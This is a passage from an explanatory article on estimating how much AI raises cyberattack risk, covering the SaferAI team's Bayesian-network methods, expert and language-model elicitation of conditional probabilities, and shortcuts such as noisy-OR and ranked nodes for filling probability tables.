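The same problems arise inside a tactic when the team splits it into techniques. The team uses one of three rules, depending on how many of the techniques the attacker needs and how many the attacker can try.

**AND** applies when the attacker needs every technique. Murray and colleagues multiply the techniques' expected probabilities of success, which is correct if the techniques are independent or if each probability is conditional on success at the techniques before it. For two techniques with the success rates of the original example, multiplying the averages gives 0.25, while the correct figure is 0.41. The general AND formula in the methodology paper is also wrong, because it drops a failed technique from the product instead of setting the product to zero. The paper's formula for a whole path avoids this mistake by multiplying the probabilities of all the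 required steps.

**OR** applies when one success is enough and the attacker can try all the techniques. An attacker might get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, for example. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one works is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

The last term subtracts the cases in which both techniques would work, because the first two terms include them twice. With two techniques that each succeed half the time, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. But in the example, an attacker who fails with one technique is probably unskilled and will probably fail with the other. The probability that both would work is 0.41, so the correct figure is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.59. Ignoring a common cause such as skill therefore makes the OR calculation too high, although it makes the AND calculation too low.

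Here the expert should estimate the second technique's chance of success *given that the first has failed*. In the example this is 0.18, so the chance that at least one technique succeeds is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59. An expert who instead gives the second technique's general success rate of 0.5 will overestimate how much a second option helps.

Alternative routes can also share a step. Suppose two routes both start with the same break-in, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and each then needs one further step, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Both routes fail if the break-in fails, so the correct calculation applies the OR formula only to the two further steps, which gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Applying the formula to the full routes, each with probability 0.3, gives 0.51, which is too high. Murray and colleagues handle shared nodes this way, but still assume the rest of the routes are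 independent.

**CHOICE** applies when any one technique would be enough but the attacker can try only one. For instance, an attacker may send stolen data out over the network or have an insider carry it out, but trying one could expose the attacker and rule out the other. The probability of success is an average, weighted by how often attackers choose each technique:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{choose } A)\,P(A \text{ works} \mid \text{choose } A) + P(\text{choose } B)\,P(B \text{ works} \mid \text{choose } B)$$

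The conditions under which success is estimated matter because attackers may choose techniques that suit them. Suppose half of attackers are skilled, and technique A works for 90 percent of skilled attackers and 10 percent of unskilled ones, while technique B works for 50 percent of both groups. If attackers chose at random, they would succeed 50 percent of the time with either technique. If the skilled ones chose A and the unskilled ones chose B, the overall success rate would be 70 percent. AI could therefore raise the success rate just by helping attackers choose, even if it made neither technique more effective.

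### Repeated use of one tactic

Dependence also makes it harder for experts to give one probability that covers every use of a tactic, as the nine-scenario study requires. For example, attackers might have to move through three computers, one after another, to reach the files they want.

The chance that all three moves succeed depends on how their outcomes are related, as well as on how often each move succeeds. If each succeeds half the time, the chance that all three succeed is 0.125 when the moves are independent, 0.365 with the skilled and unskilled attackers of the original example, and 0.5 when a method that has worked once always works again. Experts who agree about single moves could therefore give estimates for all three that differ by a factor of four.

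Repeating a step raises the probability of success when the repeat is a second chance instead of an extra requirement. For execution in the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues note that attackers must run their code on several machines, which lowers the probability, but may be able to try another technique if one fails, which raises it. The team settled on 50 percent, with a range from 20 to 90 percent.

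Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success less than they would if the attempts were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 0.5 chance of success, would give a 0.875 chance of at least one success. In the two-type example, the chance is only 0.635 because unskilled attackers usually fail all three times.

The "previous tactic" can also be unclear when an attacker uses the same tactic more than once. An attacker may gain higher privileges on one machine, move to a second and then need higher privileges there too, so neither privilege escalation nor lateral movement is complete before the other begins. Separate nodes for each use would restore the order, but the analyst would have to decide how many times a typical attacker uses each tactic.

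## Asking experts and language models for conditional probabilities

Few cybersecurity experts have ever estimated the probability of an attack that uses AI nobody has built yet. Risk analysts use structured procedures to make such estimates more careful. The SaferAI team chose IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Hemming and colleagues described in a 2018 practical guide. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions more than once and hear each other's views in between.

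### Two rounds and four numbers

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe how they apply IDEA. Each expert first receives the whole risk model, the benchmark tasks and background such as past incident rates, and, working alone, estimates every factor and writes down their reasons. The team then identifies the factors on which the experts disagree most, and the experts discuss these as a group. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, question them about their reasons. Afterwards the experts read a summary of the discussion and estimate the factors again, alone. They don't have to agree or even change their answers, because the team combines the second estimates mathematically.

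Each estimate consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the first two. The confidence must be between 50 and 100 percent.

The fourth number is there to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a range that is 90 percent certain to contain the answer usually give one that is too narrow. In IDEA, the experts choose a range first and then judge how confident they are in it. If an expert gives a range of 45 to 80 percent and is 60 percent confident in it, the team can fit a distribution that leaves a 40 percent chance of a value outside the range. If the team had asked for a 90 percent range instead, the expert might have given the same 45 to 80 percent.

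Murray and colleagues rely on the 2018 guide for the claim that this works. Their own elicitation exercises can't confirm it, because a test of overconfidence needs questions with known answers. If a well-calibrated expert is 80 percent confident in each of 100 ranges, about 80 of them should contain the right value. Nobody knows the right value for an attack with hypothetical AI. The team gives its experts some simple calibration exercises beforehand, but good calibration on those may not carry over to questions about future AI.

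### One full question

Most questions about attack steps contain two conditions, the AI's capability and success at the previous step. Put together from the team's published wording and its ransomware scenario, a question about execution, the step in which attackers run their own code, would go roughly like this:

> A ransomware group of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, groups like this manage to run their code 50 percent of the time once they are inside a company's network. Now suppose the group has full access to an AI model, and the hardest BountyBench task the model can solve is finding a certain flaw in the web server program Gunicorn. Once inside the network, how often would the group manage to run its code?
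>
> 1. What is the lowest plausible value?
> 2. What is the highest plausible value?
> 3. What is your best guess?
> 4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The "true value" is the average over many attempts, so the range should express only the expert's uncertainty about that average. "Can solve" means that the AI succeeds at this task more than nine times out of ten, succeeds at easier tasks too, and usually fails at harder ones. "Full access" means that the experts should ignore any safeguards the AI's developer has built in.

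The expert has to infer the AI's general abilities from one solved task, and then infer the success of real criminals from those abilities. Murray and colleagues encourage the first inference by asking experts to consider what else an AI at this level could do, as well as the skills the task requires. The expert then answers the same question for easier and harder tasks, and each answer fills one row of the node's table.

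### Answers to a different question

Experts may ignore a condition without noticing. Celeux, Corset and colleagues (2006), in *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions*, built a network for the wear of a component in French nuclear power plants. They name conditional probability as the main difficulty for experts without training in statistics. In their example, experts can estimate how common throat cancer is among smokers and in the whole population, but when asked about non-smokers, most tend to repeat the figure for the whole population. Celeux and colleagues base this on practical experience, not on an experiment.

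The same mistake would make AI look less useful to attackers than it is. In the three-node example at the start, attacks succeed 10 percent of the time with low-capability AI and 20 percent with high-capability AI, or 13 percent overall. An expert who gives the overall 13 percent when asked about low-capability AI lowers the estimated uplift from 2 to about 1.5.

Celeux and colleagues catch such errors by also asking for the overall probability, which must equal the weighted average of the conditional probabilities. Here the expert's answers would give 0.70 × 0.13 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.151, not 0.13, so they are inconsistent.

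Finding which number is wrong is harder. In one of Celeux and colleagues' examples, an expert puts an overall probability at 0.25, but the three rows of the table imply only about 0.18. To close the gap by changing only the row for a case that occurs 1 percent of the time, the expert would have to set that row's probability to 6.85, which is impossible. They advise changing a row that applies often, and in this example raising the probability for the most common case from 0.25 to 0.35 is enough. The SaferAI team could use this check only if its experts also estimated how many attackers have AI of each level.

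Experts can also confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. In the three-node example, 46 percent of successful attacks involve high-capability AI, but only 20 percent of attacks with such AI succeed. Incident reports make this mistake easier because they mostly describe attacks that succeeded.

### The malware workshop

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) was an early trial of questions about benchmark tasks. The questions covered a single attack step, in which a criminal group has used targeted phishing against a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and now has to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

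The team invited twenty experts in cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two of them could not attend and two had to leave halfway through the two-hour online session. Seven answered every question, but the team excluded two of them for misunderstanding the questions, which left five experts for the three hardest tasks.

The workshop used five tasks from Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read it and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise their estimate. They worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation split between them. The table gives the average revised estimate of the probability that the malware step succeeds.

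| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve complex problems would help them a lot. Group B objected that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to handle many connected problems. They added that few criminals know how to use such an AI well.

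The discussions cleared up some misunderstandings. On the easiest task, one expert in group B went from 75 percent to 30 percent. But the discussions did not make the two groups agree. After a single five-minute discussion of the first task, the groups' first estimates for the second task already averaged 43 and 27 percent. The groups were too small to tell whether the discussions caused this gap or whether like-minded experts happened to land in the same group. Either way, agreement within one panel can be misleading, since group A alone would have shown close agreement on 72 percent and group B alone on 38 percent.

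Murray and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers, using a Bayesian method that gives less weight to tasks on which the experts disagreed. According to the curve, the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, which is the uplift of 5 to 10 percentage points that the paper reports. For an AI that could solve all of Cybench, the estimate was 40 to 65 percent. The team meant the curve to show the general trend, not exact values.

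A task that takes people longer does not always require a more dangerous skill. Two of the three experts who stayed in group A to the end gave a lower estimate for the third task than for the second, even though some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed their estimates upward. One of the two found the third task more tedious than creative and thought an AI that could solve the second would be more useful for malware.

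The participants also wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. The "nine times out of ten" definition in the later methodology paper answers the last question. In a reply to a reader of the online post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers wrote that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. They worried that broader questions would make this worse, because the experts would imagine very different attacks.

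### Nine experts on ransomware

For the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues ran the procedure on one full scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. The scenario had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers, so each expert had to give 200 numbers, with written reasons, in each of two rounds. The team had already left out attack steps with a baseline probability of at least 85 percent, since AI could hardly raise those.

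Some of the factors the experts discussed have little to do with what a hacking benchmark measures. On the number of attackers, some experts argued that technical skill is not the main barrier to becoming a ransomware criminal. Newcomers usually need to join an established gang, and one gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new groups to work on their own. Some of the widest disagreement was over the chance that a victim pays. Many experts could not see how to infer an AI's negotiating skill from its hacking skill. Some pointed out that older models tended to be good at everything or at nothing, whereas newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work but no better at writing.

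Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts were less sure of the estimates on which they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means that the expert gave wider ranges when further from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The team takes this as a sign that some experts adjust their uncertainty well while others may be consistently over- or underconfident.

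This measure has several weaknesses. It compares experts with each other, not with the truth, as Murray and colleagues say, and all nine could be far off. An expert who knows something the others don't should be both confident and far from the average. The calculation also leaves out the fourth number, the expert's confidence in the range. A 20-point range held with 60 percent confidence reflects much more doubt than the same range held with 95 percent confidence, but both count as equally wide.

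The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, their disagreement about quantities grew, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. If a step already succeeds 80 percent of the time, AI can raise that probability by at most a quarter, but it could multiply the number of attackers by five or fifty. Close agreement on a probability may therefore only mean that the experts had a narrow range of estimates to choose from.

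Estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty for BountyBench than for Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it informs, or the five tasks the team chose from it may cover a wider range of difficulty.

Two experts gave unusual answers. One estimated a factor *with* AI at a third of its baseline value, and the team suspects that this expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one factor. This expert may have ignored the condition or may have believed that the benchmark had nothing to do with the factor, and the written reasons are the only way to tell which.

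### Language models in place of experts

The nine scenarios together need thousands of estimates, far more than a panel of volunteers could supply, so the team used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for the other eight. In the report on their 2026 workshop about AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues give the same reasons for using language models, namely that human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI and the area of risk.

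Murray and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas: a specialist in network defence, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona had a background, a way of reasoning and a bias. The model first broke the benchmark task into steps and judged what an AI that could solve it would be capable of. Then it set a plausible range for the risk factor, weighed the arguments, checked whether the result made sense, and gave a final estimate. The team dropped the second round because early experiments showed that it did not noticeably improve the estimates.

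The team also ran the model on the ransomware scenario that the nine experts had estimated. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its quantity estimates were often lower than the experts', by up to 70 percent.

These differences multiply, so if the model's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 60 percent too low, the total would be 94 percent too low. Even if the probability estimates for five steps were each only 6 percent too low, the estimate for the whole attack would be 27 percent too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

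Part of this gap may come from the instructions. In the methodology paper's prompts, the team told the model that it had been overconfident in the past and that it should allow for the time attackers lose correcting an AI's errors. They also described the network defender as conservative about what attackers can do. The same instructions might lower human experts' estimates too. Murray and colleagues give another reason for the gap, that the model treated success at competition tasks as weaker evidence of success in real attacks than the experts did.

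The five personas also disagreed with each other less than the nine experts did. This may be because they were all the same model, and a paragraph of biography may not change its answers much, though they may also have agreed for good reasons. Their uncertainty followed their distance from the group less consistently than the experts' did. The experts' estimates of total risk became more uncertain for more capable AI, but the model's did not.

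Narrow ranges can distort the result even when the best guesses are reasonable. Suppose the baseline number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 60. The team's formula for quantities gives an average of (5 + 4 × 10 + 60)/6 = 17.5. If a language model then estimates 11 groups with AI, within a range from 8 to 16, the average falls to 11.3. AI now seems to reduce the number of attackers by a third, although the most likely number has gone up. Murray and colleagues found this effect in several scenarios. They think it helps explain why, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, their results show less risk with the AI of 2025 than without AI.

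The model's estimates sometimes fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. In the ransomware scenario, its most likely value for the chance that a victim pays was 34 percent with the best AI of 2025 and 30 percent with AI that could solve the hardest tasks. The team suggests that the model's estimates may have reflected each task's relevance to the attack step, or may have tracked difficulty better than the team's own ranking. The experts, by contrast, saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers. The malware workshop shows that people can also have a sensible reason to lower their estimates for a harder task.

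SaferAI tested its simulated experts further in a separate report, which Murray and colleagues summarise in the methodology paper. The model could identify the hard Cybench tasks from their descriptions, and its estimates of uplift generally rose with difficulty. The estimates also moved in the right direction when the team made the attackers more skilled or the defences stronger. The model's figures and reasons closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. According to the nine-scenario study, its estimates tend to agree with those of the more cautious humans.

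In another check, the team took AI models with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and had the simulated experts estimate uplift from each score separately. The two estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the method is consistent, but the estimates would also be close if both stayed near the baseline. None of these tests shows whether the estimated uplift is the right size.

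*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper from the German research centre CISPA, also presents language models as cheap stand-ins for panels of experts. It argues that the models have learned from research papers and threat reports, do reasonably well on forecasting questions, and can give reasons that people can inspect. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe found it promising that simulated experts' risk estimates correlate highly with those of humans or with known values. But a high correlation only means that the estimates rise and fall together. Estimates that were always exactly 70 percent too low would still correlate perfectly. The workshop paper also mentions ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems but does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

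Filling in a conditional probability table is harder than making a single forecast because the rows have to be consistent with each other. The nine-scenario study in effect tested this, since the model had to fill in a row for each of ten tasks per benchmark. An error of a few points matters little in one row, but it can turn a small rise between two rows into a fall. Asking the model for the whole table at once might prevent this, but it might also produce a smooth pattern that reflects the layout of the question more than any knowledge of attacks.

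### How much agreement with nine people proves

Nine people are a small sample, so their average depends on who took part. If experts' best guesses for a probability have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the averages of two separate panels of nine would typically differ by 5 or 6 points by chance alone. On probabilities, the language model may therefore be about as close to this panel as a second human panel would be. That makes it a reasonable substitute if the aim is to find out cheaply what such a panel would say.

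A larger panel would reduce the effect of chance. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters on similar questions about biological risks. The median expert estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With 46 experts in each panel, the chance difference in the example above would shrink to between 2 and 3 points. But a larger panel does not correct a mistake that most of its members share.

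Experts and language models can also share mistakes, because the model learned from the same kind of public reports that experts read, and both started from the same baseline figures. A simple rule, such as always answering five points above the baseline, might also come close to the experts' probabilities. Comparing the model with such a rule would show how much of the agreement comes from its reasoning about AI.

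The nine experts also chose to take part, while 34 others the team approached did not. If people who worry about AI were more likely to accept, the panel's estimates may be too high, and the model's lower estimates of quantities could be closer to the truth. Comparing the two sets of estimates cannot show which is right.

It also covers only one scenario. The model's estimates for espionage by leading states, for instance, were not compared with a human panel's, and there is much less public information about such attackers than about ransomware gangs. One cybersecurity expert checked all of the model's uplift estimates for implausible values, but seeing a finished number may pull a reviewer's own judgement towards it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the experts who reviewed their baseline estimates.

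## Reducing the number of probabilities experts must give

In the ransomware exercise for the nine-scenario study, each expert made 50 estimates per round, even though every risk factor depended on only one benchmark. Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. A more realistic network would take much longer, because each parent added to a node multiplies the size of its conditional probability table.

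A node with $n$ two-state parents needs a separate distribution for each of $2^n$ combinations, and three parents with five states each have 125 combinations. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, give the general formula. If the parents have $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ states and the node itself has $s_c$, the experts must supply

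$$(s_c - 1) \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n$$

probabilities. The formula subtracts 1 because the probabilities in a row add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. If the node with three five-state parents has five states itself, the experts must give 500 numbers.

This growth is why the nine-scenario study uses one benchmark per risk factor. With five levels each of Cybench and BountyBench, a factor that depended on both would need 25 estimates instead of 5, and the ransomware scenario would need 250 per expert instead of 50. If the team also added a two-state parent for the attackers' skill and a three-state parent for the victim's defences, each factor would need 150 estimates. The drawback of using one benchmark is that a factor may depend on skills that neither benchmark measures alone.

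Long tables also make the answers worse. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* (Das, 2004) points out that bored and tired experts don't apply the same criteria throughout, so answers given far apart may contradict each other. Some of the combinations in a long table are also hard to imagine. In Das's example, a small company's efficiency depends on its staff's morale, their training and the managers' expertise. Few experts can picture a company with excellent morale, hardly any training and incompetent managers. A cybersecurity expert would have the same trouble with an AI that solves the hardest Cybench task but only the easiest one in BountyBench.

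### Noisy-OR

The best-known shortcut is noisy-OR, which Pearl described in his 1988 book. It applies when the node and its parents are all yes-or-no variables and each parent is a possible cause of the same effect. The expert gives one number for each cause, its strength $p_j$, which is the probability that this cause would produce the effect by itself. One more number, the background probability $p_0$, covers all the causes that the model leaves out. The formula for any row of the table is

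$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - p_0) \prod_{j} (1 - p_j)^{x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if cause $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The effect fails to occur only if the background and every cause that is present all fail to produce it, so the formula multiplies their probabilities of failure.

Suppose a node represents whether criminals break into a company this year. The causes are a phishing campaign against its staff, with strength 0.4, an unrepaired flaw in its web server, with strength 0.3, and a set of its passwords for sale online, with strength 0.2. The background probability is 0.05. If all three causes are present, the probability of a break-in is

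$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.681$$

The same four numbers determine the other seven rows. For example, the probability is 0.05 with no cause present, 0.43 with the phishing campaign alone and 0.601 with the campaign and the flaw. With ten causes, the expert would give 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

The wording of the question matters here too. An expert asked how likely a break-in is when only the phishing campaign is present should answer 0.43, because this includes the background. If the analyst enters this answer as the strength, and does the same for the other two causes, the probability of a break-in when all three are present rises from 0.681 to 0.726.

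Murray and colleagues set the background probability to zero in the methodology paper for simplicity, though they acknowledge that their models don't include every path to success. Setting it to zero can exaggerate uplift. If AI raises the strength of a single cause from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk doubles when the background probability is zero. When the background probability is 0.05, the risk rises from 0.145 to 0.24, a factor of about 1.7.

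Noisy-OR assumes that each cause acts through its own mechanism, that one working mechanism is enough to produce the effect, and that whatever stops one mechanism does not affect the others. Pearl's example is a burglar alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. Drury and colleagues consider these assumptions too strong for many real systems, and cases where they fail are easy to find in cybersecurity.

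Some causes work only together. For example, a stolen password may be useless without the code from the employee's phone, while the two together let the attacker in 80 percent of the time. Each has a strength of zero alone, so noisy-OR also gives zero for the pair, apart from the background. The analyst could raise both strengths to 0.55 to get about 80 percent for the pair, but the model would then give an attacker with only the password a 55 percent chance of getting in.

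One cause can also block another. If a phishing campaign prompts the company to change all its passwords, the passwords for sale become useless. The probability with both causes present should then be 0.43, the same as with phishing alone, but noisy-OR gives 0.544. Adding a cause can never lower the probability in noisy-OR, so the formula can't represent a defence as an ordinary parent.

### Ranked nodes

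Fenton, Neil and Caballero introduced ranked nodes in 2007 for variables with ordered states, such as low, medium and high. The expert supplies a weight for each parent and a number for how much the outcome varies when the parents' states are known. The analyst chooses a rule for combining the parents. The simplest is a weighted average.

Suppose the strength of a company's defences depends on how well it maintains its software, with weight 2, and how well it trains its staff, with weight 1. A simple version of the method divides a scale from 0 to 1 into thirds for low, medium and high, and places each parent at the middle of its third. If maintenance is high (5/6) and training is low (1/6), the weighted average is

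$$\frac{2 \times 5/6 + 1 \times 1/6}{3} = 0.61$$

The computer then centres a bell curve on 0.61 and cuts it off at 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 54 percent of the area lies in the middle third and 37 percent in the top third. These are the probabilities of medium and high defences. The computer fills the other eight rows in the same way.

A weighted average lets good maintenance make up for poor training. That would be wrong if one careless employee could undo all the maintenance. The analyst can instead choose a rule that gives the weakest parent the most influence, but the same rule then applies to every row. The method also can't handle parents whose values have no natural order, such as the victim's industry.

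Experts may not know what a weight of 2 means, and they usually have to try several values until the table looks right. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) tests a version in which the experts instead estimate a few whole rows of the table, and the computer searches for the weights that best fit those rows. A node with three parents needs eight such rows.

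### Das's weighted sums

Das's method avoids combinations of parent states that experts can't picture. The expert considers one state of one parent at a time, such as very high morale, and imagines the other parents in the states that most often go with it. The expert then gives the child node's distribution for that case. For three parents with five states each, the expert gives 15 distributions and a weight for each parent, instead of 125 distributions.

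To fill a row, the computer takes the distribution for each parent's state and adds them up according to the weights. Suppose the expert gives a company with very high morale an 80 percent chance of being efficient. The figure is 10 percent for one with very little training and 5 percent for one with very poor managers. If the weights are 0.2 for morale and 0.4 each for training and managers, a company with all three features has a chance of

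$$0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

This method could make it practical to add a second benchmark. If an AI's level on Cybench usually matches its level on BountyBench, the experts need to give only a weight for each benchmark and five estimates, one for each level the AI could reach on both. Suppose they estimate that an attack step succeeds 40 percent of the time when the AI is at level 2 on both benchmarks and 60 percent of the time when it is at level 4 on both. With equal weights, the estimate for an AI at level 4 on Cybench and level 2 on BountyBench is 50 percent.

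But an average always lies between the numbers that go into it. If the step requires both kinds of skill, the weaker one should limit the attackers, and the right answer may be close to 40 percent. The method also can't represent two parents whose combined effect is greater than the effect in either one's typical case.

Full tables rarely exist, so Das doesn't test the method against them. Das instead argues mathematically that the weighted sums reflect how experts reason. The paper's strongest practical evidence is that software based on the method has helped to build many networks for defence problems.

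### Intermediate nodes

An analyst can also split a large table into smaller ones by inserting nodes between the parents and the child. A yes-or-no node with six yes-or-no parents needs 64 probabilities. If three of the parents feed into one new yes-or-no node and the other three into another, each new node needs eight probabilities and the child needs four, or 20 in total. The experts give these 20, and the network uses them to calculate the child's probability for each combination of the six original parents.

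Parents in the same group can still interact in any way, but a parent in one group can change the other group's effect only through its own group's node, which has just two states. The grouping therefore works best when the new node stands for something real. FAIR-BN's vulnerability node, for example, summarises the attackers' capability and the strength of the defences before the network calculates losses. Experts find it much harder to estimate probabilities for a node added only to shrink a probability table.

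Murray and colleagues suggest a similar solution for the nine-scenario study, a hidden variable that combines several benchmark scores into one measure of AI capability. With five levels of capability, each risk factor would need five estimates again. The link between scores and capability would have to be worked out only once, and some of it could come from the scores of existing AI models instead of from experts. The drawback is that two AI models with the same overall capability would have the same effect on every attack step, even if one was better at cryptography and the other at finding flaws.

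Drury and colleagues published a model in September 2025 that combines intermediate nodes with noisy-OR. The experts first sort the parents into groups, keeping parents that interact together, and describe in words how each group works. The analyst turns these descriptions into logical rules such as AND and OR. The groups have to act independently, but the parents within a group do not, and each group needs only one strength.

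This solves the problem of the password and the phone code. The two form a group with an AND rule and a strength of 0.8, while the server flaw forms its own group with a strength of 0.3. With the earlier background probability of 0.05, an attacker who has the password, the phone code and the server flaw succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.867. Without the phone code, the probability falls to 0.335, the same as with the flaw alone.

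A strict rule makes some rows of the table identical, which experts may not accept. In this example, an attacker with only the password has the same chance as one with nothing. Drury and colleagues advise starting with strict rules and adding probabilities only where needed. They have not yet compared a network built this way with an existing one.

The table shows how much work each method would save for a yes-or-no node with six yes-or-no parents.

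| Method | What the experts supply | Examples of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 64 probabilities | Small nodes in any field |
| Noisy-OR | 6 strengths and a background probability | Attack graphs and the SaferAI team's OR rule, both without a background |
| Ranked nodes | 6 weights and a spread | Teamwork in software projects, oil and gas supply chains |
| Das's weighted sums | 12 probabilities and 6 weights | Defence |
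| Two intermediate nodes | 20 probabilities | FAIR-BN; techniques grouped under tactics in the nine-scenario study |

The nine-scenario study does not use ranked nodes or Das's method, and would gain little from them now because its tables have only about five rows. They would be useful if the team added a second benchmark, the attackers' skill or the victim's defences.

### Comparisons with full tables

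Blomaard and colleagues tested several shortcuts on tables that experts had filled in completely, from networks about bees, household food supplies and polar bears. They also tested InterBeta, in which experts describe the child node only for the best and worst combinations of parent states. The method fits a curve to each answer and blends the two to fill the rows in between. Experts can improve the blend by giving each parent a weight.

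The largest table, on sea ice in the polar bears' habitat, has 72 rows with four possible states each. The "distance" below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the rows, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The last column gives the share of rows in which the shortcut and the full table have the same most likely state.

| Method | Numbers needed | Distance | Same most likely state |
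|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each parent | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Ranked nodes, weights found by computer | 32 | 0.28 | 54% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |

InterBeta with parent weights performed well for a method that needed 96 percent fewer numbers than the full table, but it got the most likely state wrong in about a quarter of the rows. Asking more questions did not always improve the results. When Blomaard and colleagues added a row from the middle of the table to this version, the distance rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

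These results are probably too favourable to the shortcuts, because the computer chose the weights that best reproduced the full table. Experts would have to guess the weights without seeing it. But the full table is only a record of what experts said, and tired experts may have filled in parts of it carelessly, so a shortcut that differs from it could be closer to the truth.

Blomaard and colleagues also report an earlier study of noisy-MAX, an extension of noisy-OR to nodes with more than two states. In two of the three networks examined, noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the tables well. An analyst therefore can't assume that it suits a given node, and should at least ask the experts to estimate a few of the generated rows directly.

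Another variant of InterBeta may suit questions about future AI. Instead of the two extremes, experts choose one good and one bad combination that they know well, and the method calculates the rest. Cybersecurity experts could then estimate probabilities for attacks that use AI they have worked with, and the formula would calculate those for AI that solves every benchmark task. In the tests, this variant was often about as accurate as using the extremes, but it became less accurate when the two chosen combinations were too similar. That could be a problem here, because experts' experience with today's AI may cover too narrow a range.

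### Making each answer cheaper

Another way to reduce the work is to keep the full table but make each answer quicker. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes a network about cancer of the oesophagus that needed about a thousand probabilities. The two cancer specialists who had to supply them struggled with mathematical notation and found it hard to imagine a hundred patients with the same rare features. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks to look neat.

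The team then wrote out each question in plain words and printed a vertical scale beside it with both numbers and words. They had chosen the words by asking people which expressions they used and how far apart these were in meaning:

| Expression | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Probable | 85% |
| Expected | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | 25% |
| Improbable | 15% |
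| Impossible | 0% |

With this scale, the specialists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. They liked having both words and numbers as labels, and relied more on the words when they were unsure. But they read "improbable" as 5 percent or less, because cancer doctors avoid telling patients that anything is impossible. Cybersecurity experts may have their own habits, so an analyst would need to check how they understand the words.

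At that speed, an expert could answer the ransomware scenario's 50 questions in about 20 minutes, and the 250 questions for two benchmarks in less than two hours. Experts using the IDEA procedure would take longer, because they must also give a range, a confidence level and written reasons. Van der Gaag and colleagues wanted only rough first answers, and planned to refine the ones that most affected the network's results. The SaferAI team could do the same, using the full procedure only for those estimates.

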